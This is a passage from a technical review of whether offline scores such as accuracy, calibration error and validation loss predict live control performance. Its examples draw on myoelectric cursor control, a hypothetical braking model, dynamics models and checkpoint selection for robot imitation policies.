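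How well offline accuracy predicts online control also depends on the task. In this posture task, the decoded angle sets the position of the virtual hand, so R² measures almost exactly what the participant needs. When the decoder instead sets a cursor's velocity, as in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, the user can keep adjusting the direction until the cursor reaches the target.

The decoders in the posture task also differed only in how much they had been trained. Decoders built with different algorithms or sources of training data differ in other ways, which an offline score may not capture.

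### Does training on the user's own data help?

Hariri, Englehart and Scheme found such a case in *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (October 2026). "Calibration" in their title means collecting data from the user to train the controller, whereas the calibration that ECE measures is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

Sixteen able-bodied people each used nine controllers in random order, without knowing which one was active. Four hand and wrist gestures moved a cursor in four directions, and stronger contractions moved it faster. Participants tried to reach 36 targets with each controller. They had 8 seconds per target and had to stay on it for 0.75 seconds.

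Six controllers had learned only from 306 other people. Of the other three, Within-5 learned from scratch on five repetitions of each gesture by the participant. FT-1 and FT-5 started from Base, one of the six, and continued training on one or five repetitions. In the table, path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled, and stopping distance is how far the cursor slid past the target's edge:

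| Controller | Training data | Offline accuracy | Targets reached | Path efficiency | Stopping distance (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-5 | Others, then user | 90.6% | 67.2% | 59.7% | 19.5 |
| Within-5 | User | 89.9% | 67.9% | 55.7% | 19.0 |
| FT-1 | Others, then user | 84.4% | 68.2% | 58.3% | 21.1 |
| Triplet | Others | 73.1% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 7.7 |
| Segmented | Others | 72.7% | 72.7% | 64.2% | 9.0 |
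| Base | Others | 71.3% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 10.3 |
| RestLoss | Others | 71.2% | 70.8% | 64.6% | 6.7 |
| Proto | Others | 71.1% | 68.1% | 63.1% | 11.6 |
| RunNorm | Others | 59.9% | 69.4% | 65.0% | 6.1 |

The rank correlation between offline accuracy and targets reached is −0.27, which is not clearly different from zero. Choosing FT-5 for its offline score gives a selection regret of 5.5 percentage points compared with Segmented, but this could also be due to chance. The difference in trajectories is much more reliable. Every controller trained only on other people gave more direct paths, fewer changes of direction, fewer overshoots and shorter stopping distances than any controller trained on the user. A score combining these four measures was better for the controllers trained only on other people in all 16 participants.

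Comparing FT-5 with Base is the most informative because FT-5 is Base trained further on the user's data. The extra training raised offline accuracy by 19.3 points but made all four trajectory measures worse. Hariri and colleagues suggest that FT-5 overfitted to a few minutes of prompted contractions in one posture, which made it sensitive to the changes in effort and posture that occur when people pursue a target.

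The experiment does not establish this explanation, because the two groups of controllers also converted contractions into speed differently. Controllers trained only on other people needed contractions about 2.2 times stronger to reach the upper speed threshold. The gap in path efficiency remained after Hariri and colleagues adjusted for cursor speed. But that adjustment does not account for how sharply speed responds to a contraction, and a gentler response may make stopping easier. Participants had also practised with Base for up to five minutes, which may have favoured similar controllers. Running Base and FT-5 with the same speed settings, after equal practice, would be a cleaner test.

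Higher accuracy did not seem to harm control. Once the analysis accounted for whether a controller had trained on the user's data, accuracy was no longer related to trajectory quality. Five of the six controllers trained on other people had offline accuracies within 2 points of each other, so the study cannot show whether accuracy would correctly rank a more varied set of such controllers.

RunNorm scored low offline partly because of the order of the test recording. It rescales its input using running averages of the user's signals, and the recording began with 3 seconds of rest, so those averages at first reflected only a relaxed arm. During steering, the user alternates between rest and movement, and RunNorm reached more targets than any of the three controllers trained on the user.

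Data from use can avoid the limits of prompted recordings. Campbell, Eddy and colleagues (2024), in *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control*, had participants steer a crosshair towards planets in a game. Because the planets' positions were known, the program could infer the intended direction and relabel signals that the decoder had misclassified. The decoder updated every ten seconds, and in later tests it outperformed decoders trained on prompted recordings, even after the researchers had shifted the electrodes by 45 degrees. As in DAgger, the training data came from situations that the learner's own actions had produced. The method works only where a program can infer what the user wants.

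### Why single gestures may be easier to predict

Continuous control requires a new prediction several times a second, while discrete control requires only one after each complete gesture, such as a swipe of the wrist that dismisses a phone call. *Big data in myoelectric control* (Eddy, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) reports 93.0% accuracy on six such gestures by 306 people who were not in the training data. Hariri and colleagues classified 200-millisecond windows from the same collection of recordings into five classes, and the best model they tried on new users reached 79.3% accuracy.

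A whole gesture provides more evidence than a short window. If each window were right 79% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over nine windows would be right about 98% of the time. Neighbouring windows tend to share errors, so the real gain is smaller.

The user of a discrete system gets no response until the gesture is over, much as in a prompted recording. This matters more than higher accuracy, which alone would not make the offline score a better predictor of live performance. An error can't change the rest of the same gesture, so the share of recorded gestures that the system recognises should be close to the share of commands that work in use. A user may still repeat a failed gesture more forcefully, and everyday gestures may differ from prompted ones. Eddy and colleagues tested only recordings, so whether offline accuracy ranks discrete systems correctly in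 live use remains open.

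## Can a well-calibrated model still control badly?

A model can be better calibrated than another and still be much worse for control, even when the controller acts on a predicted probability. An example of such a controller is a car that brakes when the predicted risk of a crash exceeds a limit. Calibration seems more relevant here than most of the offline scores so far, which measure how close a prediction is to a recorded value, because a limit of 20% means little if a predicted 20% does not correspond to a real 20%.

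Suppose that a car without an emergency brake records a log with two kinds of states. In routine states, 95% of the log, 2% lead to a crash. The other 5% are near-misses, and 40% of those do. Overall, 3.9% of states lead to a crash. Model C predicts 3.9% everywhere. Model D distinguishes the two kinds of states but exaggerates the risk in both:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction in routine states | 3.9% | 5% |
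| Prediction in near-misses | 3.9% | 55% |
| Accuracy (above 50% counts as "crash") | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.036 |
| Crashes if the car brakes above 20% | 3.9% | 1.9% |

C does better than D on both offline scores. But a controller that brakes when the predicted crash risk is above 20% never brakes if it uses C, and brakes in every near-miss if it uses D. If braking always prevents the crash, using D instead of C halves the crash rate.

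### What a low calibration error leaves out

C always predicts the overall frequency, so its ECE is 0, like that of the constant grasp forecast earlier. Such forecasts lack what *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) calls sharpness, which means that predictions lie close to 0 or 1.

The Brier score counts both calibration and sharpness. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give its standard decomposition:

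Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, so it is 0.0375 for every model on this log. Reliability is the average squared calibration error. Resolution measures how much the crash frequency differs between groups of states with different predictions. C has zero for both, so its Brier score is 0.0375. D's poor calibration adds 0.0020 to its score, but separating the near-misses subtracts 0.0069, which gives it a better score of 0.0326. D also has the lower log loss, 0.141 against 0.165. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, relies mainly on the Brier score and log loss, with ECE as a secondary metric, to avoid rewarding constant predictions.

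These scores are still averages over the logged states. Model E predicts the correct 2% in routine states but 19% in near-misses. It beats D on accuracy (96.1%), ECE (0.011) and log loss (0.133), and its Brier score is almost the same (0.0328). But 19% is below the limit, so the car never brakes. E's error of 21 percentage points affects only the 5% of states that are near-misses. D's error of 3 points in routine states adds about twice as much to the log loss because routine states are 19 times as common.

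A rare error can matter even more when a planner searches for the safest action. Suppose a model predicts a risk below 1% for one in every hundred logged actions, but the real risk of those actions is 10%. This adds at most 0.001 to the ECE. But a planner that always picks the action with the lowest predicted risk may choose such actions at nearly every step, much as planners favour action sequences whose results the model overestimates.

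### Does calibration survive a change in conditions?

If near-misses make up 30% of states, perhaps because the controller follows other cars more closely than the recorded driver did, C's ECE rises to 0.095 and D's to 0.066, so D is now better calibrated. C still ranks higher on accuracy, at 86.6% to D's 80.6%, even though the crash rate is 13.4% with C and 1.4% with D.

C loses its calibration because it gives the same prediction to states with different risks, so the prediction's average accuracy depends on the mix of states. If D were corrected on the old log to predict 2% and 40%, it would stay calibrated under any mix of these two kinds of states. Real models usually fall between C and the corrected D, and they may also be used in kinds of states that the log lacks.

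The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs (logits) by a single number fitted on held-out data. It would not fix D even on the old log, because with two outcomes it never moves a prediction across 50%, and D's 55% prediction needs to drop to 40%.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested such corrections on image classifiers by distorting the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on slightly distorted images, but the error grew considerably with the distortion. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, degraded less. On handwritten digits, one method for estimating uncertainty had the lowest accuracy on normal images but by far the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones.

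Newer models still have this problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections improved the calibration of recent image models under mild distortion but could make it worse under severe distortion. After correction, the recent models still had lower calibration errors than older ones, even under severe distortion.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 420 models trained on eight tasks, using real changes such as new hospital scanners and different locations instead of artificial distortions. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on unshifted data, so choosing a method by its ECE on the original data can favour one that is worse calibrated after a shift. Ensembles improved calibration on both shifted and unshifted data, and classifiers built on large pretrained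 models were better calibrated on both than those trained from scratch. Methods designed for shift did not necessarily improve on simpler ones.

The effect on rankings is clearest in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues compared 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images. As they corrupted the images more severely, the ranking of the networks agreed less with the ranking on clean images, and at the third level of severity little of the original ranking remained. On two of the datasets, networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an ECE of 0.023 on clean images, and general-purpose networks had an ECE of 0.024. Under heavy simulated cloud, these rose to 0.44 and 0.25. One correction roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

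Lehmann and colleagues also let the models decline to answer when their confidence was low. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models still answered almost every time. A controller that hands over to a person only when its confidence is low would fail in the same way.

Developers who know how conditions will change can try to correct for it in advance. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, did this for 30 medical image tasks in which the frequencies of the classes, such as benign and malignant, changed. Temperature scaling was not enough, so they added a constant for each class to the correction and weighted the calibration data by the expected new frequencies. Calibration error then stayed close to zero even when the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest.

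This correction assumes that each class looks the same before and after the change, which is plausible for a disease that becomes more common. The assumption is false in the driving example, where near-misses account for 51% of crashes in the old log and 90% after the change. The correction would turn a model's correct predictions of 2% and 40% into 7% and 72%. A better correction gives more weight to logged near-misses. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that such weighting requires that the outcome probabilities within each kind of state stay the same and that the old data cover the new states. If a controller's own actions lead it into unrecorded states, the old data don't cover them, and no weighting can supply what is missing.

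### When acting on a prediction makes it look wrong

All these image studies involve external shift, meaning that the classifiers' predictions did not affect the next image or its correct label. A controller's predictions, however, can change the outcomes used to score them.

With D in control, the car brakes in every near-miss, so none of them ends in a crash. D predicted a 55% chance of a crash in these states, so its ECE computed from these drives rises from 0.036 to 0.056 at the original mix of states. C never causes the car to brake, so its predictions remain correct on average and its ECE stays at 0. C therefore also scores better than D when calibration is computed from live driving.

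Recalibrating D on the new data would be worse, because it would lower D's predicted crash risk in near-misses to 0%, and the car would stop braking in them. To avoid this, the model has to predict the risk of a crash if the car doesn't brake, and a developer can only check that prediction in cases where the car didn't brake. Dynamics models have an advantage because they take the action as an input, so they can give separate predictions for braking and not braking.

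### Do better-calibrated dynamics models give better control?

*Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning* (Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas, 2021) compared several kinds of dynamics models on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum with a motor that turns the lower link. The reward is the height of the lower link. The planner, which was the same for every model, drew 100 random sequences of ten actions and executed the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward.

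For a continuous prediction, one can check calibration by recording where each real outcome falls in the predicted distribution. If the model is calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, and so on. The calibration error in the table is the largest departure from this even spread, with 0 as the best value. The likelihood ratio compares the model with a simple baseline that ignores the current state, and higher is better. In the last column, 0% is the reward of random actions and 100% is what the planner earns with the true dynamics:

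| Model | Calibration error | Likelihood ratio | Variance explained ten steps ahead | Control reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.046 | 2 | 4% | −1% |
| Neural network with fixed uncertainty | 0.156 | 32 | 79% | 95% |
| Mixture network | 0.085 | 95 | 90% | 98% |
| Autoregressive network, one component | 0.080 | 125 | 87% | 98% |
| Autoregressive network, ten components | 0.068 | 119 | 87% | 98% |

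The linear model was the best calibrated but controlled no better than random actions, while the worst-calibrated model reached 95% of the attainable reward. Like Model C, the linear model has uncertainty estimates wide enough to match its large errors, but its predictions contain little information about which action is better. The rank correlation (rho) between calibration error and reward is +0.30, where −1 would mean that calibration ranked the models perfectly. Likelihood has a rho of 0.90 with reward. With five models, three of them practically tied, neither coefficient is precise, but the linear model's failure is beyond doubt.

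Kégl and colleagues also tested a version in which the models predict raw angles, which jump from 180 to −180 degrees when a link passes the top. The autoregressive network with one component had the lowest calibration error but earned only 73% of the attainable reward. The same network with ten components had the highest likelihood and earned 96%. When a link is near the top and could fall to either side, a single bell curve has to be wide enough to cover both outcomes, so it also gives a high probability to positions in between, where the link will not be. Several components can represent the two outcomes separately.

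Without such jumps, the planner did not need probabilities. It got 98.7% of the attainable reward using only the one-component network's average prediction, and 98.2% when it also used the uncertainty, so calibration can't have mattered much to those plans.

The comparison has two limitations. The offline scores come from a fixed set of recordings, but for the control tests each model was retrained repeatedly on data from its own planner, so the comparison is between kinds of models rather than the same trained models. The calibration errors in the table are also for predictions one step ahead. The planner looks up to ten steps ahead, and at ten steps the linear model was no longer the best calibrated.

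Malik and colleagues did find that calibration improved control. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts, using its current dynamics model to plan, and adds the results to its data.
2. The model trains on one part of the data.
3. A second, small model learns from the other part how to convert the predicted probabilities into observed frequencies.
4. The agent plans with the corrected predictions in the next round.

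Because each round includes new data from the agent's own actions, the correction doesn't rely only on old recordings.

In one experiment, the agent ordered perishable goods for a store simulated from sales of 100 products at a supermarket chain in Ecuador. It had to minimize the number of units that spoiled plus the number that customers wanted but could not buy. Recalibration reduced this total from 20,506 to 16,793, or by 18% (the paper's text gives 14%). Spoilage rose from 1.0% to 2.2% of the units shipped, but shortages fell from 5.4% to 2.8%, so the uncorrected model had led the agent to order too little.

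Calibration matters more here than in the braking example because the size of an order depends directly on the forecast. When spoilage and shortages cost the same, the best stock for a single day is the median of demand, so if the predicted median is too low, every order is too small. In the braking example, D's errors never moved a prediction across the braking limit. The store's orders do not affect how much customers want to buy, so there is also no shift caused by the agent.

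On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent's actions do affect the states it encounters. The recalibrated model came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, and Malik and colleagues report that it needed half as much data as the previous leading method. However, the curves show the highest reward reached so far, which would hide any later decline. In cartpole, a related task, the recalibrated model was also more accurate and had narrower uncertainty ranges, so better calibration may not explain the whole improvement.

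Malik and colleagues also prove that the value of a policy computed in a calibrated model equals its real value, averaged over the states the policy visits. Consistent with this result, model C correctly predicts that a car that never brakes will crash in 3.9% of states, while model D predicts 7.5%. But C doesn't indicate when to brake. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model may still work well if it ranks the available actions correctly.

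The two studies' results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Malik and colleagues corrected the probabilities of a single model, which improved its calibration with little or no loss in other respects. Kégl and colleagues compared different kinds of models, where a well-calibrated model could still predict very poorly. A developer who ranks models from different families is making the second kind of comparison.

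### A phone agent with worse calibration and lower success

*Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with agents that operate phone apps, seems at first to support calibration as a guide to control performance. At each step, one model proposes up to three actions, such as taps or scrolls. A second model, the evaluator, scores them, and the agent executes the highest-scoring one.

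The evaluator learned from recorded steps with two losses. One trained it to score the recorded action above the alternatives. The other, the pointwise loss, trained it to estimate separately each action's probability of matching the recorded one. When Tang and colleagues removed the pointwise loss, calibration worsened and AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.934. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen matching action scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one. The agent's completion rate on 116 phone tasks also fell from 35.3% to 29.3%, a drop of about twice the standard error of the difference.

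Poor calibration alone cannot have caused this drop. The agent takes the action with the highest score, so a correction that changes the scores but not their order leaves every choice the same. Removing the pointwise loss must have changed the order of some actions. When at least one proposed action matched the recording, the evaluator picked a matching one 91.1% of the time with the loss and 89.0% without it.

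A difference of 2.1 points per decision can add up over a task. If any wrong choice made the task fail and errors were independent, eight decisions would be enough to reduce success by the observed proportion. AUROC does not directly measure this per-decision difference because it also compares actions from different screens, which are never alternatives in the same decision.

Calibration matters more when an agent can stop or ask for help, because it then has to compare its confidence with a fixed threshold. Zollo and Zemel compute the ECE of this kind of confidence for robot policies, but ECE doesn't measure how good a policy is. A policy that succeeds in 40% of rollouts and always has 40% confidence has an ECE of 0. Another that succeeds in 75% of rollouts but always has 90% confidence is the better controller, even though its ECE is 0.15.

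### Decision calibration

A controller needs probabilities to be right only as far as its choice depends on them. This requirement is called decision calibration. One checks it by grouping states by the action the controller takes and comparing the average prediction in each group with the observed frequency. For the car, this means one comparison for the states in which it brakes and one for those in which it doesn't. Both use the frequency with which a crash would follow without braking.

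This is easier to check than full calibration when there are many possible outcomes. A model of the next state may produce thousands of different forecasts, too many to test one by one, but a controller with two actions sorts them into two groups. If the test has to hold for every possible braking limit, it becomes as strict as ordinary calibration.

Model C passes this test too. The car never brakes with C, so all states fall into one group, where the average prediction and the crash frequency are both 3.9%. D fails, although its errors never change what the car does. A decision-calibrated model lets the controller correctly estimate the loss from its own choices, but the model may still lack the information the controller needs to make good ones.

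To compare the choices themselves, one can compute their cost. Godau and colleagues recommend the expected cost:

EC = Σₖ P(k) Σⱼ cₖⱼ Rₖⱼ

P(k) is the frequency of class k in deployment, cₖⱼ is the cost of decision j when the true class is k, and Rₖⱼ is the share of class k cases that receive decision j. If the probabilities are calibrated, the best rule is to choose the decision with the lowest predicted cost. Recalibrating the probabilities and then applying this rule lowered the cost by 25% on average in the medical tasks, compared with using uncorrected probabilities. Decision thresholds tuned on the old data did not carry over to the new class frequencies.

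The same predicted probabilities can rank differently for two controllers that weigh crashes and hard stops differently. In the driving example, a braking limit of 20% is right if a crash carries five times the penalty of a hard stop. With penalties of 5 and 1, the expected penalty per state on the original log is 0.195 for C and E and 0.145 for D, so D ranks first. If a crash carries 30 times the penalty of a hard stop, the limit falls to 3.3%. The car then brakes in every state with C and D, for a penalty of 1 per state, but only in near-misses with E, for a penalty of 0.62. D's overestimate in routine states, which was harmless at the 20% limit, now makes D worse than E.

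Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, measured calibration at the point of decision. The predictor monitors a coding agent and stops the run once its confidence in either success or failure reaches 95%. Cao trained it on runs by some agents and applied it to runs by others, using 4,989 runs by ten agents on the same 500 tasks. Cao then compared the predictor's average confidence when it stopped a run with how often its predictions were right.

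Calibration error usually differed little between new agents. Among pairs of agents scored by the same predictor, the median difference was 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure. But two errors persisted across different training sets and stopping limits. Confidence was too high by about 0.14 when the predictor predicted that gpt-5-mini would succeed, and by about 0.11 when it predicted that claude-opus-4.6 would fail. These values remained after correcting for each agent's overall success rate. Neither error clearly reappeared on a second benchmark, where the predictor's confidence was never high enough to stop a gpt-5-mini run as a success.

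## Does early stopping on validation loss choose the right checkpoint?

Most of the comparisons so far were between different models. But developers also have to choose a checkpoint within a single training run, because they save one at regular intervals and can deploy only one of them.

In supervised learning, developers usually choose a checkpoint by early stopping. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they compute the validation loss, which is the loss on held-out data. Training loss tends to keep falling throughout training, but validation loss typically falls and then rises once the model begins to fit details peculiar to the training data. Developers stop training when validation loss starts to rise and keep the checkpoint where it was lowest.

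Early stopping on validation loss works if the held-out data resemble the inputs the model sees in use and a lower loss means better outputs. Performance also has to change about as smoothly as the loss, since otherwise the checkpoint with the lowest loss could be much worse than its neighbours. And because the rule picks the same checkpoint whatever the developer plans to do with it, it assumes that one checkpoint suits every use. These assumptions are reasonable for an image classifier, but at least the first fails for a policy, because its actions change its inputs.

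Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues ran an early test in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). They trained policies on human demonstrations of simulated tasks, such as putting a can in a bin or hanging a tool on a frame. For policies that received object positions directly, they tested a checkpoint every 50 epochs over 2,000 epochs, with 50 rollouts each. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a success rate 10% to 100% below that of the best checkpoint in the same run, where 100% means that it never succeeded. The last checkpoint's shortfall was in the same range.

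The lower end of this range could be noise. If all 40 checkpoints of a run had a true success rate of 80%, the highest of the 40 measured rates would average about 91%, so a typical checkpoint would seem 12% worse than the best. Chance can't explain a checkpoint doing nearly 100% worse than the best.

### Why neighbouring checkpoints perform so differently

Control performance can change sharply between checkpoints with nearly the same validation loss. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, using a simulated two-legged walker. They made the learning problem as easy as they could, with 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, a deterministic expert and simulator, and a network that could represent the expert's policy. Validation loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward swung widely, even from one weight update to the next.

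They also took a checkpoint that walked well, moved its weights by small steps in two directions, and ran each altered policy 20 times. The loss changed almost linearly over this small region, while the reward jumped up and down.

The plant from the earlier examples, x′ = 1.2x + u, shows how this can happen. Suppose the expert applies u = −0.3x, so deviations shrink by 10% a step, and two successive checkpoints output −0.45x and −0.15x. Both differ from the expert by 0.15x, so they have the same loss. The first multiplies a deviation by 0.75 each step, while the second multiplies it by 1.05, which makes it 131 times as large after 100 steps.

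Training produces such jumps because it computes each update from a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep moving around the best values without settling. The feedback loop then turns small random changes in the weights into large changes in reward, which Block and colleagues call gradient variance amplification. They tested 278 variations of the training procedure. Larger batches and a quickly falling learning rate, which both make the updates less random, steadied the reward. Other network sizes and standard regularisation did not help. The swings persisted even when the learner received fresh demonstrations at every step, so a lack of data was not the cause.

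Larger batches and lower learning rates make training more expensive. A cheaper remedy is to keep an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights and deploy that:

new average = (1 − a) · old average + a · current weights

With a small a, the average changes slowly and the random movements largely cancel. In the example, the mean of −0.45x and −0.15x is −0.3x, the expert's response. Averaging the weights of a neural network doesn't exactly average its outputs, but it reduced the swings in every setup that Block and colleagues tried, and never lowered performance. They also analyse a simplified problem in which the reward drops abruptly once the weights are more than a certain distance from the right ones. With a constant learning rate that is too large, the current weights often exceed that distance even late in training, while the average stays within it.

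The same instability appeared in a language model they trained on short stories. Each word the model outputs becomes part of its next input. Checkpoints a single update apart sometimes continued the same story differently, although their validation losses were almost equal.

How much averaging helps depends on the task. The swings were milder in some of the other simulated tasks, and averaging made no difference on Cowling's robot arm for π0.5 or for Diffusion Policy trained on trimmed demonstrations. Averaging also doesn't identify the best point in a run. But if neighbouring checkpoints perform alike, a live test of one helps predict how the others will perform.

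### A loss that rises while the actions improve

Early stopping on validation loss can end training too late or too early. In some of the LunarLander runs, validation loss kept improving while control performance collapsed, so the rule would have let training continue. With policies that generate actions by removing noise, the rule can stop training far too early.

Cowling scored 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs, ten from each run, on the 25 held-out demonstrations. The table shows how the held-out loss and the action error changed between the first saved checkpoint and the last. The first figure in each cell is for policies trained on 12 demonstrations and the second for those trained on 200:

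| Model line | Final loss as a multiple of the first | Change in action error |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1.0 / 1.0 | −4% / −2% |
| Diffusion Policy, original | 3.5 / 4.7 | −2% / −29% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 2.8 / 5.3 | +3% / −18% |
| SmolVLA | 2.8 / 2.0 | +2% / −12% |

For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint in all 15 combinations of model line and number of demonstrations. Early stopping would therefore have ended all these runs at 10% of their planned length, when the action error was up to 41% above its final value.

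ACT is the exception because its loss is itself an action error. Diffusion Policy's loss measures something else, as one can see by following an action through training and use:

1. Training takes a demonstrated sequence of actions and adds random noise to it: noisy actions = α · actions + σ · noise. The noise level σ varies from example to example, and α² + σ² = 1.
2. The network receives the noisy actions, the observation and the noise level, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over all noise levels.
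3. Over a long training run on a small set of demonstrations, the network learns to pull any noisy sequence towards actions it has seen in training.
4. On a held-out frame, the demonstrator's action is not one of those. The network pulls towards a training action anyway, so its predictions become confidently wrong and the loss rises.
5. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it over several steps. The result is an action resembling one from training, and with more training it fits the situation better. The action error measures only this result.

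The same argument applies to SmolVLA, which uses flow matching, a related method in which the network predicts the direction from noisy actions to clean ones.

The noise level also affects how much an error adds to the loss. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean actions, and if the predicted actions are off by d, the predicted noise is off by (α/σ) · d. This adds 99d² to the loss at σ = 0.1 but only 0.23d² at σ = 0.9, so the same error counts about 420 times as much at the lower noise level. A slight pull towards the training actions at the end of denoising can therefore outweigh large improvements at the beginning.

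Cowling bases this explanation on earlier research and does not test it. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond Validation Loss*. They trained two diffusion policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations, then gave both the same held-out images and the same starting noise. The policies' outputs first became more alike, then less alike as each policy moved closer to its own training data. In a related test, later checkpoints had lower training loss than earlier ones at every noise level, but had higher held-out loss only at low noise levels.

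Action error may be a better stopping criterion than validation loss, and Cowling recommends it. ACT's action error came within 2% of its final value after 20,000 to 40,000 of 100,000 steps, so a developer who stopped there would skip more than half of the training steps. Only Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations was still clearly improving at the end.

However, only final checkpoints ran on the robot, so nobody knows whether success on the arm levelled off when the action error did. It may have kept rising. In a simulation experiment that Cowling cites, ACT's success rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by only 2%. If the arm behaved the same way, stopping at the plateau would lower the success rate.

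### Mean success and coverage

The closer fit to the training data also has a cost that the mean success rate can hide. Sun and colleagues measure it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts from the same starting state succeeds:

pass@k = E over c of [1 − (1 − q(c))ᵏ]

Here q(c) is the probability that a single rollout from starting state c succeeds. With k = 1, the metric is the ordinary success rate, which they call reliability. With a large k, it measures coverage, the share of starting states from which the policy succeeds at least occasionally.

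Take two invented checkpoints of one policy, tested on easy and hard starting states in equal numbers:

| Checkpoint | Success, easy | Success, hard | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 60% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 95% |
| Later | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The later checkpoint has the higher success rate but no longer succeeds from the hard states. With either checkpoint, ten attempts from an easy state almost always include a success, so the gain there adds almost nothing to pass@10. The derivative of pass@k with respect to q is k(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹, so for k = 10, a small change in q changes the result 512 times as much in a state with 20% success as in one with 60%. Pass@k therefore peaks earlier in training for larger k if training at some point starts to raise success in easy states while lowering it in hard ones.

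Sun and colleagues observed this trade-off on a simulated threading task, with 32 rollouts from each of 500 starting states. The share of states with no successes fell early in training, but later rose while the share with many successes grew. On an assembly task, pass@1 rose from 29.9% at epoch 400 to 32.8% at epoch 800, but pass@10 fell from 63.9% to 59.1%.

A further experiment connects the loss of coverage to the denoising loss. The policy for the threading task removes noise in ten steps. Sun and colleagues ran the network from epoch 800 for the first eight steps and the one from epoch 200 for the last two. This restored most of the earlier checkpoint's advantage in pass@10 but lowered pass@1. At least for this pair of checkpoints, the rising loss at low noise accompanied a real change in behaviour, even though it predicted the mean success rate poorly.

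Averaging the weights over a longer period delayed and smoothed the decline in coverage but did not prevent it. This makes sense if averaging removes random movements of the weights but leaves their long-term drift. Different learning-rate schedules mostly changed when the decline happened. Using 500 demonstrations instead of 200 generally made the decline smaller, as one would expect if it comes from overfitting to a limited set of examples.

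### Choosing a checkpoint for further training

Coverage matters most when developers will train the policy further, often with reinforcement learning or on its own successful rollouts. If the policy never succeeds from a hard starting state, it produces no successful examples of how to handle that state.

Sun and colleagues compared an intermediate checkpoint with the final one from the same run. The two had similar pass@1, but the intermediate one had higher coverage. From each they collected the same number of rollouts, added the successful ones to the original demonstrations, and trained a new policy. The table shows the new policies' results:

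| Task | Starting checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | Intermediate | 37.1% | 88.6% |
| Threading | Final | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Mug cleanup | Intermediate | 55.8% | 91.4% |
| Mug cleanup | Final | 50.2% | 86.6% |

The choice of checkpoint changed the ordinary success rate after retraining by 5 to 6 points. The intermediate checkpoint led to better results than the final one on all five simulated tasks with one reinforcement learning method, and on four of five with another.

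More coverage is not always better, though. Some much earlier checkpoints had even higher coverage but a lower success rate, which could hold them back at the start of reinforcement learning. With enough further training, they overtook the intermediate checkpoint on some tasks. The best starting point depends on the task and on how much further training the developer can do. Sun and colleagues claim only that coverage is the better predictor among checkpoints with similar success rates.

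Measuring pass@k requires many rollouts from identical starting states, which is impractical on a real robot. Average action error on held-out data can't replace it, because it generally favours later checkpoints even after coverage has begun to fall. Drawing k actions for each held-out frame and keeping only the smallest error picks checkpoints that are too early. Suppose half of a policy's actions are good and a task needs ten good actions in a row. The best of eight draws is good on 99.6% of frames, yet the policy completes the task only once in about 1,000 rollouts.

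Sun and colleagues use the whole distribution of errors instead:

1. For each held-out frame, draw many actions from the checkpoint and compute each one's squared error.
2. Find the quantiles of these errors, from the 5% quantile (the error that only 5% of the draws stay below) to the 95% quantile, and average each quantile over all frames.
3. For each quantile, take the logarithm and rescale it so that the best checkpoint in the run gets 0 and the worst gets 1.
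4. Average the rescaled values below the median to get a coverage score, and those above it to get a reliability score. Lower is better for both.
5. Choose the checkpoint whose worse score is lowest.

The low quantiles show whether the policy still produces some actions close to the demonstrator's, and the high quantiles show how bad its poor draws are. Lower scores are better, so if an early checkpoint scored 0.1 for coverage and 0.9 for reliability, a middle one 0.3 and 0.25, and a late one 0.8 and 0.05, the rule would choose the middle one. Its worse score is 0.3, compared with 0.9 for the early checkpoint and 0.8 for the late one.

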